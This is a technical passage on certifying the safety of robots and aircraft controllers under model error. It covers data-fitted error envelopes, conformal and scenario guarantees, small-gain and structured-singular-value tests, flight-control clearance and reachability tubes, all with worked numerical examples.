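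For a pendulum in the simulator PyBullet, shrinking the grid distance h from 0.011 to 0.0056 and then 0.0022 reduced the largest bound on the error in angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.066 and then 0.056 radians per second. At h = 0.0056, the paper's constants give 0.025 from the fitted function and 0.041 from the Lipschitz correction, so most of the envelope covers possible error between grid points. At h = 0.0022, a regular grid needs about 41,000 states, or about a million state-input pairs with the 25 allowed inputs. Collecting the data and solving the program took 1.9 hours.

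That is quick for a pendulum with two state variables, but the work grows steeply with the number of variables. Halving h multiplies the number of grid points by 4 for the pendulum and by 4,096 for a robot arm with six joint angles and six joint velocities. A real machine cannot visit that many states, which helps explain why all the grid studies collect their data in simulators. Sangeerth and Jagtap replace the fixed form of γ with a neural network of 400 neurons, because a badly chosen form makes the bound too wide. For their mecanum robot, data collection and optimisation together took about a day and a half. The network also adds to the correction. Its Lipschitz constant, which they set to 10, accounts for 0.17 m of the 0.2 m that they add everywhere.

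*Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* describes its guarantee as 100% correct. That holds if the Lipschitz bound on the error is right, but the paper estimates this bound from data. The slope between two measured points cannot exceed the true bound, so the steepest measured slope tends to underestimate it, and correcting for this requires extrapolation. Errors with sudden jumps, such as when a foot hits the ground, have no finite Lipschitz bound.

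The guarantee also assumes that the same state and input always lead to the same next state. That assumption led to the 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs described earlier. To avoid it, Sangeerth and colleagues repeat each measurement 1,000 times, fit the bound to the averages, and add an allowance for error in the averages. With the new bound, their controller for the same wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, completed all 1,000 runs from the same starting point without a collision. By the formula for N samples, the probability of a collision from that point is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

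The guarantee the paper derives is a different figure, 95.95%, and covers only the average trajectory, because the new function bounds the mean error. The derivation uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which the average of n runs with variance V differs from the true mean by more than δ with probability at most V/(nδ²). The proof applies this to one pair of state and input at a time, but the envelope has to hold for all pairs at once, and a grid at the stated resolution has more than two billion of them. The printed numbers do not fit the formula either. A variance of 0.007, a δ of 0.01 and 1,000 runs give a bound of 7% on the failure probability, but the paper reports 0.28%. The collision-free runs are better evidence for the controller than the 95.95% figure.

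The size of these envelopes is also puzzling. The TurtleBot's envelope allows a position error of 0.112 m in each 0.01-second step, during which the robot can drive at most 0.01 m. The pendulum's motor at full torque changes the angular velocity by 0.018 radians per second in one step, less than a third of the largest error allowed even on the finest grid. It is hard to see how any controller could counteract the worst of these errors if they occurred at every step, and both papers omit the details of how they computed their controllers.

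Finally, these functions bound the difference between a mathematical model and a simulator, and the papers assume that the simulator is close to reality. If engineers also had a bound s(x, u) on the difference between the simulator and the machine, γ(x, u) + s(x, u) would be a valid envelope for the machine, because the total difference is at most the sum of the two. Finding s requires measurements on the hardware. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

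### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for putting error bars on any predictor, however it works inside, and it needs no grid and no Lipschitz bound. In the basic version, engineers first fix the model using one set of data. They then take m new measurements, the *calibration sample*, and compute a *nonconformity score* for each, a single number that is larger the worse the prediction was. The size of the model error is a natural choice. To cover a new error with probability 1 − α, they sort the scores and use the one at position

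⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉,

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 measurements and α = 0.005, the position is ⌈0.995 × 200⌉ = 199, so the threshold is the largest score. With fewer measurements the position would lie beyond the end of the list, and the method would return an infinite envelope.

The proof assumes only that the old and new measurements are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking, so with m = 199 it is the largest with probability 1/200. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. For example, the errors of a robot picked at random from a production line can be exchangeable even though they all share that robot's quirks. Errors recorded while a battery runs down are not exchangeable,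 because the later ones tend to be larger.

This conformal guarantee needs 199 measurements for 99.5%, while Akella and colleagues took 600 for the same figure, also using the largest error. The conformal guarantee needs fewer because it is *marginal*, meaning that it averages over the draw of the calibration sample as well as over the new error. An engineer works with one particular envelope, and an envelope built from 199 measurements has a true coverage of at least 99.5% with probability 1 − 0.995^199, or about 63%. More than a third of such envelopes therefore fall short of 99.5%, although the average coverage across all of them reaches it. Calafiore uses the term calibration-conditional for the stronger guarantee, which gives a separate confidence that the particular envelope has the required coverage. The stronger guarantee is more useful for a single machine that many people will rely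 on.

Conformal prediction and scenario optimization developed separately but share one mechanism. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that choosing a conformal threshold is equivalent to solving a scenario problem with one unknown, in which the scores above the threshold are discarded constraints. They also use conformal prediction to recover a known result for scenario problems in which nothing is discarded and exactly d samples, one for each unknown, determine the solution. A new sample then violates the solution with an average probability of at most d/(m + 1). Calafiore extends this derivation to problems with r discarded samples, for which the bound is (r + d)/(m + 1). With one unknown and nothing discarded, both bounds reduce to the 1/(m + 1) of the ranking argument.

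Conformal calibration sets the size of the envelope but not its shape, because the score reduces each error to one number and the calibration only sets a threshold on that number. Engineers who want a rectangle or a set that varies with the state have to choose its proportions beforehand, usually from a separate part of the data. Calibration then scales the set up or down.

### Sets fitted by linear programming

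ConfID, the identification method of Lützow and colleagues, finds the proportions and the size together. It describes each uncertainty set as a *zonotope*, a shape formed by adding line segments centred on zero. In the plane, this is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. Engineers choose the directions of the segments, and ConfID finds their lengths, the *scaling factors* α. The pendulum has five, which limit the deviations in the starting angle, starting velocity, torque, angle disturbance and sensor reading.

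Each measured run must have an explanation within these limits. The program first simulates the planned run with the nominal model and works out, by linear approximation, how far each possible deviation would shift the output. It then introduces unknowns β for the deviations that actually occurred in that run and minimises

c · α, subject to |β| ≤ α and measured output − predicted output = M · β for every run.

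The matrix M contains the shifts, and the weights c express how much each scaling factor enlarges the set of reachable outputs. The problem is again a linear program. Reachset conformance allows a separate explanation β for each time step. Trace conformance requires a single explanation for the whole run, and simulation conformance requires one for every measured state transition.

For the corridor robot, a reading 1 cm away from the prediction could come from a push of 1 cm or from a sensor that is off by 1 cm. Pushes of up to 1 cm at every step can build up to an offset of almost 5 cm, because the steering removes only a fifth of the offset each time. The sensor error stays at 1 cm. The weights therefore make the program attribute the difference to the sensor wherever the data allow it. If the cause was a push, the model still reproduces the measured outputs, but it may underestimate the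 drift in runs longer than the measured ones. The guarantees for outputs cover runs of the measured length, which was half a second in all the comparison tests.

When the model is nonlinear, ConfID enlarges the sets to compensate for the error in the linear approximation. Lützow and colleagues tested this compensation on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. As they raised the disturbances from a quarter of their normal size to four times that size, the share of unseen runs that the uncompensated model could reproduce state by state fell from about 90% to 70%. With compensation it stayed at about 96%, and the sets were between 7% and 30% larger in each direction.

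The scenario theory gives guarantees for the fitted sets too, with a whole run as one sample. With n measured runs and d scaling factors, the average coverage is at least 1 − d/(n + 1), and

coverage ≥ 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − Σ C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

A new run can fall outside the fitted envelope only if it would have helped to determine the scaling factors, and at most d runs can do so. The unknowns β do not raise this limit, because each belongs to only one run. For d = 1 the formula reduces to the one for the largest error. A more flexible shape needs more data. For 99.5% coverage at 95% confidence, engineers need 598 runs with one scaling factor, about 1,800 with five and about 4,600 with sixteen. For the pendulum's five factors, Lützow and colleagues calculate that 500 runs give 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%, and that 98% coverage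 takes about 1,160 runs.

They checked the formulas on the pendulum by drawing 2,400 data sets of 50 to 200 runs. Coverage fell below the guaranteed level in five of them, while the formula, at 99% confidence, permits about 24. They then compared methods on the pendulum, the quadrotor and recorded data from a KUKA KR300, an industrial robot arm with six joints. The simulated quadrotor had 5% more mass and moment of inertia than its model, just as the pendulum was longer than its model. They repeated each fit on 50 data sets per system, using 200 runs to fit and 100 unseen runs to test.

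| System and relation | Scaling factors | Guaranteed average coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, trace | 5 | 98% | 98% |
| Pendulum, simulation | 3 | 99% | 99% |
| Quadrotor, trace | 16 | 92% | 97% |
| Quadrotor, simulation | 10 | 95% | 98% |
| KUKA arm, reachset | 7 | 97% | 98% |

On the quadrotor, simulation conformance, the stronger relation, required sets 1.67 times as wide in each direction as reachset conformance did, or about 2.8 times the area. Requiring trace conformance instead of reachset conformance made the sets only 1% larger, but it made a large difference to what the model could reproduce. The reachset-conformant models contained nearly all of the unseen runs step by step but reproduced none of them as a whole.

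Lützow and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they drew a box around the prediction errors in one part of the data and scaled it by conformal calibration on the rest. For trace conformance on the quadrotor, the resulting sets were 1.3 times as wide in each direction as the reachset-conformant ones, compared with 1.01 times for ConfID. Coverage also varied more, falling below 90% in up to 16 of the 50 repetitions, while ConfID's never did. The calibration there used only 12 of the 200 runs, a number chosen to match ConfID's average coverage. Twelve runs support 90% coverage with a confidence of only 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. Calibrating on more runs would have raised the confidence but also enlarged the box.

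The tests on the KUKA arm are the only ones with measurements from a physical machine. A separate scaling factor for every torque, disturbance and sensor would have required at least 24 factors, too many for 200 runs, so Lützow and colleagues grouped them into 7 for the output relations and 13 for simulation conformance. Friction in the joints changes so abruptly around zero speed that the compensation for the linear approximation grew without limit in the models fitted for simulation conformance. The researchers also filtered the signals and kept ten readings per second, so the guarantees cover only the filtered signals, not any faster vibration.

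All these guarantees require the measured runs and the later ones to be independent draws from the same distribution. Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantees therefore do not hold under changed operating conditions. If engineers choose test runs that shake the machine especially hard, the guarantees apply only to later runs of that kind. In the KUKA tests, each run was a half-second window cut at random from recordings of 34 motions, and the unseen runs were other windows from the same recordings, so the 98% is evidence only about further pieces of those motions. If a new controller moves the arm along a different path, or along the same path with a heavier load, the runs come from a different distribution and the formulas give no guarantee.

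## Worst-case certificates for linear systems

Once engineers have an error envelope, they still have to prove that the controller is safe for all of the infinitely many errors within the envelope. A single calculation can often cover them all if the model is *linear*, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output and the effects of separate inputs add up. Few machines are linear over their whole range, but many are nearly linear for small movements around one operating condition, such as level flight at a fixed speed.

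### Gain and the H∞ norm

When a stable linear machine receives a sinusoidal command, its output settles into a sinusoid of the same frequency, with a different amplitude and a shift in timing. The *transfer function* G describes both changes at each frequency ω with one complex number, G(ω). Its magnitude |G(ω)| is the *gain*, the factor by which the machine multiplies the sinusoid's amplitude, and its angle gives the shift in timing.

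The *H∞ norm* of a system G, written ‖G‖∞, is its largest gain at any frequency. It is also the largest factor by which the system can amplify any signal, sinusoidal or not, when signal size is measured as the square root of total energy. With several inputs, the gain also depends on how the command is divided among them, and the norm is the largest gain over all divisions and frequencies.

Suppose the corridor robot steers continuously and the controller commands its sideways speed. The offset is then the integral of the command. Engineers write integration as G = 1/s, where s = jω for a sinusoid and j is the square root of −1. If the commanded speed is k times the distance to a target line, the robot's offset follows the target with the transfer function

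T = k/(s + k), whose gain is k/√(ω² + k²).

With k = 1 per second, the robot follows a slowly swinging target almost perfectly, but if the target swings at 10 radians per second, the robot's swing is about a tenth as large. For any model G and controller K, this closed-loop response, from target motion to robot motion, is T = GK/(1 + GK).

### The small-gain theorem

Engineers split the real control loop into a known part M, containing the model and the controller, and an unknown part Δ, containing the model error. Each feeds its output to the other. George Zames proved in 1966 that if both parts are stable on their own and

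‖M‖∞ · ‖Δ‖∞ < 1,

then the whole loop is stable.

The proof works by tracking a signal around the loop. Let g be the product of the two norms. A disturbance of size 1 has size at most g after one pass, at most g² after two, and so on. The total, including the original disturbance, is at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is finite because g is below 1. If g = 0.8, for example, the loop amplifies the disturbance at most fivefold.

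To apply the theorem, engineers can use the frequency-shaped envelope, in which the relative error E(ω) never exceeds W(ω) in size. Suppose the error adds a signal q to the machine's output. The controller reacts, and the model's output changes by −T · q. The error acts on this change in turn and adds −E · T · q. One lap therefore multiplies the signal by −E · T, and the real loop is stable if the nominal loop is stable and

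W(ω) · |T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency.

Where the machine follows commands closely, |T| is near 1, so the model has to be wrong by less than about 100% there.

The converse of the theorem also holds. If W · |T| reaches 1 at some frequency, the set contains an error of size 1/|T| that, with the right timing, makes −E · T exactly 1. A sinusoid of that frequency then returns unchanged from each lap of the loop and never dies out. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a lecture from a workshop on robust control, shows how to construct such an error from a constant gain and a pure delay. The test therefore fails only if some error in the set destabilises the loop. But the real machine has only one error, which may be nothing like the harmful one. NASA suggests investigating further by running the constructed error in a detailed nonlinear simulation.

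The lecture's example is a machine whose model is off by up to 10% for slow commands and by more above 2 radians per second. With a controller that responds up to about 6 radians per second, W · |T| peaks at 0.3, so the loop tolerates 3.3 times the assumed error. A faster controller, which responds up to about 30 radians per second, does not tolerate the full assumed error. W · |T| reaches 1.42 at 199 radians per second, and an error of 70% of the allowed size makes the loop oscillate about 32 times a second. This controller still looks healthy on the nominal model, where its phase margin, a traditional measure of how much extra timing shift a loop can stand, is 76 degrees.

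### A delay in numbers

Suppose a radio link delays the corridor robot's commands by at most θ seconds. A delay of θ changes a sinusoid of frequency ω by a relative amount of 2 sin(ωθ/2), until ωθ reaches π. Shorter delays change it less in that range, and no delay ever changes it by more than 2. With this curve as W, the small-gain condition is

2 sin(ωθ/2) · k/√(ω² + k²) < 1.

Writing x for ωθ, squaring both sides and rearranging gives

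(kθ)² < x²/(1 − 2 cos x)

wherever the denominator is positive. The right-hand side is smallest at x ≈ 1.99, where it equals about 2.183. The test therefore proves stability for kθ below √2.183, or about 1.48. (Above x = π, where W stays at 2, the condition is easier to meet.)

The true limit is where an oscillation just sustains itself. Integration shifts a sinusoid by a quarter of a period, and the delay must supply another quarter, so ωθ = π/2. The loop must also preserve the oscillation's amplitude, so k/ω = 1. Together these give kθ = π/2 ≈ 1.57, the limit already quoted for k = 1.

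The gain limit from the small-gain test is thus 6% below the true limit, compared with 36% below for the simpler curve W = ωθ. Both the test and the true limit depend only on the product kθ, so halving the delay doubles the permitted gain. With θ = 0.2 seconds, the test permits k up to 7.39 per second and the true limit is 7.85. With θ = 0.1 seconds, the figures are 14.77 and 15.71. A sensible design would stay well below both limits, because oscillations near the true limit take a long time to die out.

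The missing 6% comes from errors that no delay can produce. At the test's limit, the harmful error amplifies the command by 35% and shifts it by 90 degrees. A delay of θ shifts a command of that frequency by 114 degrees without amplifying it. Both resulting commands differ from the undelayed command by the same amount, and W represents only the size of that difference.

### Errors in several places

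A machine with two motors has a separate error in each. Engineers could combine them into one block Δ and apply the small-gain theorem, but the block would also contain errors that carry a command from one motor to the other.

NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) includes a machine in which motor 2 affects output 1 ten times as strongly as it affects output 2, while motor 1 has no effect on output 2. The controller feeds each output back to its own motor. If the model error Δ is unrestricted, an error of size 0.196 can destabilise the loop. That error leaks the command for motor 1 into motor 2, whose effect returns to output 1 amplified tenfold. If the leak is physically impossible, no signal can get from channel 1 to channel 2, so the tenfold coupling is not part of a loop. Each motor's response can then be off by anything up to 100% without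 destabilising the system, about five times the unrestricted figure. The report leaves the engineer to decide whether such a leak could occur.

Ruling out leaks does not always help. For a simplified spinning satellite, the unrestricted margin is 0.0995, and even without a leak, the satellite becomes unstable if one actuator is 10% too strong and the other 10% too weak. Either actuator alone could be off by far more than 10% without causing instability. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) warns that testing one loop at a time can be too optimistic.

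The *structured singular value*, μ, takes account of where the errors can occur. At each frequency,

μ(M) = 1/(size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

and μ is zero if no allowed Δ does this. A zero determinant means that some signal returns from a lap unchanged. If engineers scale the errors so that the largest in the envelope has size 1, the loop is stable for all of them exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency. *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) credits Doyle and Safonov with introducing μ independently. If Δ is unrestricted, μ equals the largest gain of M, as *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* (2022) notes, and the test becomes the small-gain test again. Ruling out errors can only make the smallest harmful one larger, so structure can lower μ but never raise it.

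The usual test also treats the unknown parameters as fixed in time, so it does not cover parameters that vary during a run.

### Why engineers compute bounds on μ

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large problems. Engineers compute an upper and a lower bound instead. An upper bound below 1 proves that the loop is stable for every allowed error, while a lower bound above 1 proves that some allowed error destabilises it. If 1 lies between the bounds, the test is inconclusive.

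The usual upper bound comes from a change of units:

μ(M) ≤ the minimum over D of the largest gain of D M D⁻¹,

where D contains one scaling factor for each separate error. In the two-motor example, engineers could express the signals of channel 2 in a unit a thousand times smaller. The coupling of 10 from channel 2 to channel 1 then becomes 0.01, while the relative errors of the two motors, being pure ratios, stay the same. The largest gain drops from 5.09 to almost exactly 1, which is the true value of μ.

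The two bounds often nearly meet. NASA analyses a flexible machine that vibrates at 13 radians per second, with 20% uncertainty in both the frequency and the damping. One controller responds little at such high frequencies, and the bounds show that it tolerates about 3.2 times the assumed uncertainty. Another is faster and contains a filter tuned to the predicted vibration. It has the larger phase margin on the nominal model, 65 degrees against 55, but the bounds prove that it is stable only while both parameters stay within 3.7% of their nominal values. The lower bound also supplies a harmful case, a vibration at 12.5 radians per second instead of 13.

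No theorem limits the gap between the bounds in general. *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026) describes a drone with at least 16 uncertain parameters, for which the bounds did not converge. The worst cases found by search met the required phase margin of 17.5 degrees, but according to the guaranteed figures, the true worst case might not. The paper argues that such extreme conditions could be unlikely in practice. That may be true, but relying on it replaces the worst-case certificate with a judgement about probability.

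Engineers must also find the frequency at which μ peaks. *dkpy* (2025), which describes a Python package for robust control, states that the usual test checks only a list of frequencies. A lightly damped structure can produce a peak so narrow that it falls between two of them. Bates, Mannchen and colleagues ran into this problem with a Harrier jump jet in *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*. μ never exceeded 0.35 on a grid of 50 frequencies, or 0.18 on a grid of 100, whose points happened to lie further from the peak. A search that treated the frequency as an unknown found a peak of 0.86.

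A proof also has to cover the frequencies between the grid points. Roos, Döll and Biannic (2012), in *Flight Control Laws*, compute the upper bound at one frequency, raise it slightly, and calculate the whole interval over which the raised bound holds. They remove that interval and repeat until no frequencies are left.

### Designing for the worst case

So far, engineers have checked a given controller. In *synthesis*, a computer searches for the controller with the best worst case. H∞ synthesis minimises the largest amplification from disturbances to unwanted outputs. Its basic form assumes that the model is correct and guards only against the most harmful disturbance. μ-synthesis minimises the peak of μ, and so guards against the most harmful combination of disturbance and model error.

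NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025) describes the standard procedure for μ-synthesis, which alternates between two calculations. The first holds the scaling factors D fixed and finds the best controller K, which is an ordinary H∞ problem. The second holds K fixed and finds the best D, which is the upper-bound calculation for μ. The procedure may stop at a controller that is not the best even among similar ones, which NASA calls its most serious limitation. This affects the quality of the design but not the validity of the certificate, since engineers can check the resulting controller. If they simplify the controller, they need to repeat the check. In one example, the procedure produced a controller with 80 internal states, which the lecturer then reduced to five.

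NASA also compares three controllers for a flexible rocket that is unstable without control and bends at about 6 radians per second, assuming a 3% error in the bending frequency. H∞ synthesis that left out this error produced a controller that cancels the predicted bending, and its stability is guaranteed for only 0.76 times the assumed error. μ-synthesis raised the figure to 2.48. A controller tuned by classical methods reached 15.9, though it tolerated smaller general errors in gain and timing than the H∞ controller did. Worst-case synthesis protects against the errors engineers specify, but only to the extent that their performance requirements allow.

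### From a stable loop to a physical limit

Stability means that deviations die out once the disturbance ends, but a stable robot may still swing into a wall before that happens. Engineers therefore also use μ to bound how much the loop amplifies disturbances into unwanted output. They add a fictitious error block that feeds the unwanted output back as a disturbance. If the loop stays stable for every combination of an allowed model error and a fictitious block with a gain of up to 1/γ, the amplification is below γ. In one of NASA's examples, the nominal loop amplifies tracking commands into tracking errors by a factor of at most 1.13, and the largest factor over all the allowed model errors is about 2.16.

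Converting such a factor into centimetres requires a limit on the disturbance and a gain that relates peak disturbance to peak displacement. Suppose a steady push of 1 newton bends a flexible arm by 1 cm, and the arm's damping ratio is 0.1, so it swings for a while after each push. Its H∞ norm is 5.03 cm per newton, which means that a sinusoidal push with a peak of 1 newton eventually moves it by at most 5.03 cm. But a push that switches between +1 and −1 newton in time with the arm's own swing moves it by up to 6.39 cm. An engineer who read the H∞ norm as a limit on position would wrongly conclude that these pushes could never make the arm hit an obstacle 6 cm away.

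The correct factor is the *peak-to-peak gain*, the total area under the absolute value of the arm's response to a unit impulse. The engineer must also allow for the starting position and speed, and check that the motion stays small enough for the linear model to apply. Reachable tubes bound the position directly, step by step.

The conversion is easier if the disturbance is made up of known sinusoids. *Integrated modelling of microvibrations induced by Solar Array Drive Mechanism* (2021) studies the vibrations that a satellite's solar-panel motor causes. The paper validates its model with telemetry from orbit, then computes the worst-case effect on the satellite's pointing over the whole range of uncertain parameters, which random simulations can only sample. At one rotation speed, the worst case exceeded the pointing requirement at a critical frequency.

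### Clearing flight control laws

Before a new aircraft flies, its manufacturer has to show that the control software keeps it safe throughout the permitted range of speeds, altitudes and loads, a process called *clearance*. The standard industrial method in the early 2000s was to choose a grid of flight conditions and, at each one, test every combination of the largest and smallest values of the uncertain parameters, or 2ⁿ combinations for n parameters. The method assumes that the worst case is always one of these combinations.

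Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen, in *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques*, found that the assumption that the worst case is an extreme combination of parameter values can be false. They analysed the pitch control of a research Harrier with five uncertain parameters at seven flight conditions between 200 knots and hover. At three of the seven, the worst case was not an extreme combination. In the worst case at 110 knots, for example, the moment of inertia and the centre of gravity, two of the three most influential parameters, were both near the middle of their ranges. μ-analysis was also faster than the standard method with more than eight uncertainties.

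At 90 knots, the aircraft would tolerate a sixfold error in gain according to the standard method and a fivefold error according to μ-analysis. Part of the difference is real, because μ-analysis allows a different error in each control loop, while the standard method applied the same error to all of them. The rest comes from the slightly stricter safety criterion used in the μ-test.

Proving stability can take a lot of work. Roos and colleagues analysed a model of a flexible passenger aircraft with four uncertain parameters: the fuel in the centre and outer tanks, the payload, and the position of the centre of gravity. Their first upper bound on μ was above 1, so it did not prove stability. They then used *branch and bound*, which divides the parameter ranges into smaller boxes and computes bounds for each. Once the gap between the bounds was below 15%, they had proved the aircraft stable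 for every combination of the four parameters. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

Industry was cautious about the method. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) reports how ten flight-control specialists from manufacturers assessed five new clearance techniques for a European research group. The specialists valued μ-analysis because it can clear a continuous region of parameters in one test. But they found its existing form too conservative for clearance and unable to handle criteria that require nonlinear simulation, such as a limit on the angle of attack during a sharp pull-up. They recommended using it at the end of the design phase or the beginning of clearance. They considered the most promising technique to be a computer search for bad cases, which handles any criterion but may miss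 the worst case.

A later EU project, COFCLUO, developed both kinds of technique with Airbus. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, a region that a μ-type method fails to clear may still be safe, and the method may give a wrong answer if the simplified model it requires is not close enough to the aircraft's nonlinear equations. At the time, Airbus relied mainly on grids and random simulations. It intended to use the new methods during development and might propose them to the airworthiness authorities after gaining confidence in them.

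Certificates computed at separate flight conditions also do not cover the transitions between them, which need other methods. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) computes μ at a series of design points for a drone that switches from hovering to winged flight. The guarantee holds where μ is below 1, which is the case at most points, but μ is above 1 at one point for roll and two each for pitch and yaw. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to a linear model with constant errors, while the real drone accelerates from each point to the next.

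## Worst-case certificates for nonlinear systems

The gain tests work because the effects of separate pushes on a linear model add up. In a nonlinear machine, the effect of a push depends on what the machine is doing at the time, so these tests no longer apply. A patch of ice that barely moves a car at walking pace can spin it round at motorway speed. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss point out in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* that simulated runs can show that a system is unsafe but cannot guarantee that it is safe, because there are infinitely many starting states and disturbances to try. A computer can cover all of them by calculating how a whole set of states evolves at once.

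### Moving a set through the model

The exact reachable tube usually cannot be computed. Althoff, Frehse and Girard note in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2021) that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a state is reachable. Software therefore computes a larger tube that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. If the larger tube avoids the unsafe set, the machine does too. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may be unable to reach the states in the overlap.

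The software gets from the set at one time step to the set at the next as follows.

1. Check that the current set, together with the inputs, lies inside the certification domain. If not, stop without a certificate.
2. Replace the nominal model by a linear approximation around the centre of the set, and move the set through it.
3. Add a bound on the error of that approximation.
4. Add the error envelope for the states and inputs in the current set.
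5. Check the new set against the unsafe set, and repeat.

When the sets are zonotopes, these operations are short calculations. Huang and colleagues write the next set as

f(c) + μ + J · G + Q + H,

where c is the centre of the current set, G its line segments and J the matrix of the model's slopes at c. The envelope over the current set has midpoint μ, and H is a box with the envelope's half-widths. Q is a box that bounds the linearisation error.

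The size of Q depends on how strongly the model curves. For one variable that stays within r of the centre, the linearisation error is at most ½ × B × r², where B is the largest magnitude of the model's second derivative over that range. Suppose a robot drives 0.2 m per step at a heading θ, so that it moves sideways by 0.2 sin θ. The second derivative never exceeds 0.2 in magnitude. If the heading is uncertain by 0.2 radians either way, the error is at most ½ × 0.2 × 0.2² m, or 4 mm. With an uncertainty of 0.4 radians, the bound rises to 16 mm.

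Splitting a set in two can reduce the linearisation error considerably, because the error grows with the square of the range. In the heading example, each half has an error of at most 1 mm instead of 4 mm. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss let the user set the largest acceptable error. If a set exceeds it, the program splits the set and propagates each half separately, so the number of sets can keep growing. *Set-Based Reachability for Low-Thrust Spacecraft in Two-Body and Cislunar Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 paper, still uses this scheme and splits each set in the direction that contributes most to the error.

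The method can also cover the motion between time steps. For each interval, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss enclose the sets at its start and end in one convex shape, then enlarge that shape until it contains every curved path between them. If a robot could clip a corner between two time steps, the tube would overlap that corner.

The computed set also grows, less obviously, when the software simplifies it. Each step adds line segments to the zonotope, so the software regularly replaces it with a simpler shape that contains it. If a square set turns by 45 degrees at each step and the software encloses it in an upright square each time, each enclosure is √2 times as wide as the square inside it. After eight steps the real set is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide. Control theorists call this the *wrapping effect*. For linear models whose equations do not change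 with time, Althoff, Frehse and Girard describe how to avoid it by reordering the calculation, and some methods for linear models handle more than a thousand state variables. Nonlinear models have no equally general remedy.

### The corridor robot, solved

For the corridor robot the whole calculation fits on one line. If the offset lies within r of the centre line, the next offset lies within

r(next) = 0.8r + 0.04.

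The model is already linear, so there is no linearisation error to add. Starting exactly on the centre line, the tube widens to 0.04 m, then 0.072, 0.098 and 0.118, by smaller and smaller amounts. It stops growing where r = 0.8r + 0.04, that is, at

r = 0.04 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 m.

The walls are at 0.5 m, so at least 0.3 m of clearance remains, regardless of the order in which the errors occur. The 0.2 m bound can't be tightened, because a steady push of 4 cm to one side brings the robot arbitrarily close to it.

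The calculation maps the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 onto itself, so a robot that starts inside it stays inside for any number of steps. Such a set is called *invariant*. The bound shrinks for a robot that starts further out. If it is within 0.45 m of the centre, it is within 0.40 m one step later. The real robot therefore never touches a wall if it starts between the walls, provided the 4 cm envelope holds across the whole corridor. If the engineers measured the error only within 0.3 m of the centre line, they can still certify every start in that region, because the tube never leaves it.

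Feedback stops the growth. Each step multiplies old errors by 0.8 before adding a new one, so a push of 4 cm contributes 3.2 cm to the offset one step later and 2.6 cm the step after that. The contributions add up to 20 cm. If the robot does not steer, old errors keep their full size and the tube widens by 4 cm at every step.

### Random errors and steady errors

An engineer might instead test the steering in simulation by drawing a new error at random from the envelope at each step, as Akella and colleagues did with their robots. For the corridor robot this gives a much rosier picture. An error drawn uniformly between −0.04 and 0.04 has a standard deviation of 0.04/√3, or about 0.023 m. The standard deviation s of the offset settles where

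s² = 0.8² · s² + 0.023²,

which gives s = 0.023/0.6, or about 0.04 m. The worst case of 0.2 m is thus about five standard deviations away.

If a post stands in the corridor with its edge 0.18 m to the right of the centre line, the robot can reach it only when nearly all the recent errors are close to their maximum and point to the right. The probability that the robot is beyond 0.18 m at any given step is below one in a billion, so a million simulated runs of 200 steps would almost certainly show no collision. But if the floor slopes and pushes the robot 4 cm to the right at every step, which is still within the same error envelope, the robot hits the post on the eleventh step.

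Errors from a sloping floor do not cancel as independent errors tend to, so a better test would draw one error per run and hold it constant. About one run in twenty would then have an error above 3.6 cm and end at the post.

Holding the error d constant does not reveal the worst case for every controller. The controller that overcorrects, with e(next) = −0.8e + d, is most at risk when d changes sign at every step, so a tester would have to guess the most harmful pattern for each controller. The tube calculation gives 0.2 m for both controllers without this guess, because it depends only on the factor by which old values of e shrink.

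### Barrier functions

A tube follows the machine through time. Engineers can also prove safety by checking a condition on a single step, if they can find a suitable function h of the state that is positive at safe states and zero at the safety limit. For the corridor robot, h can be the distance to the nearer wall, 0.5 − |e|. Suppose for a moment that the nominal model f is perfect, and require every input u to satisfy

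h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The controller may then use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining distance in each step, so h can shrink but never becomes negative. A function for which such an input always exists is a *control barrier function*.

On the real machine, the next state is f(x, u) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ Λ. If h has the Lipschitz bound L, the error can lower it by at most L · Λ:

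h(f(x, u) + d) ≥ h(f(x, u)) − L · Λ.

To guarantee the original condition on the real machine, engineers must therefore demand more of the model:

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x) + L · Λ.

The term L · Λ is the entire margin added for model error. In continuous time, by the same argument, the margin is the length of the gradient of h times a bound on the error in the state's rate of change.

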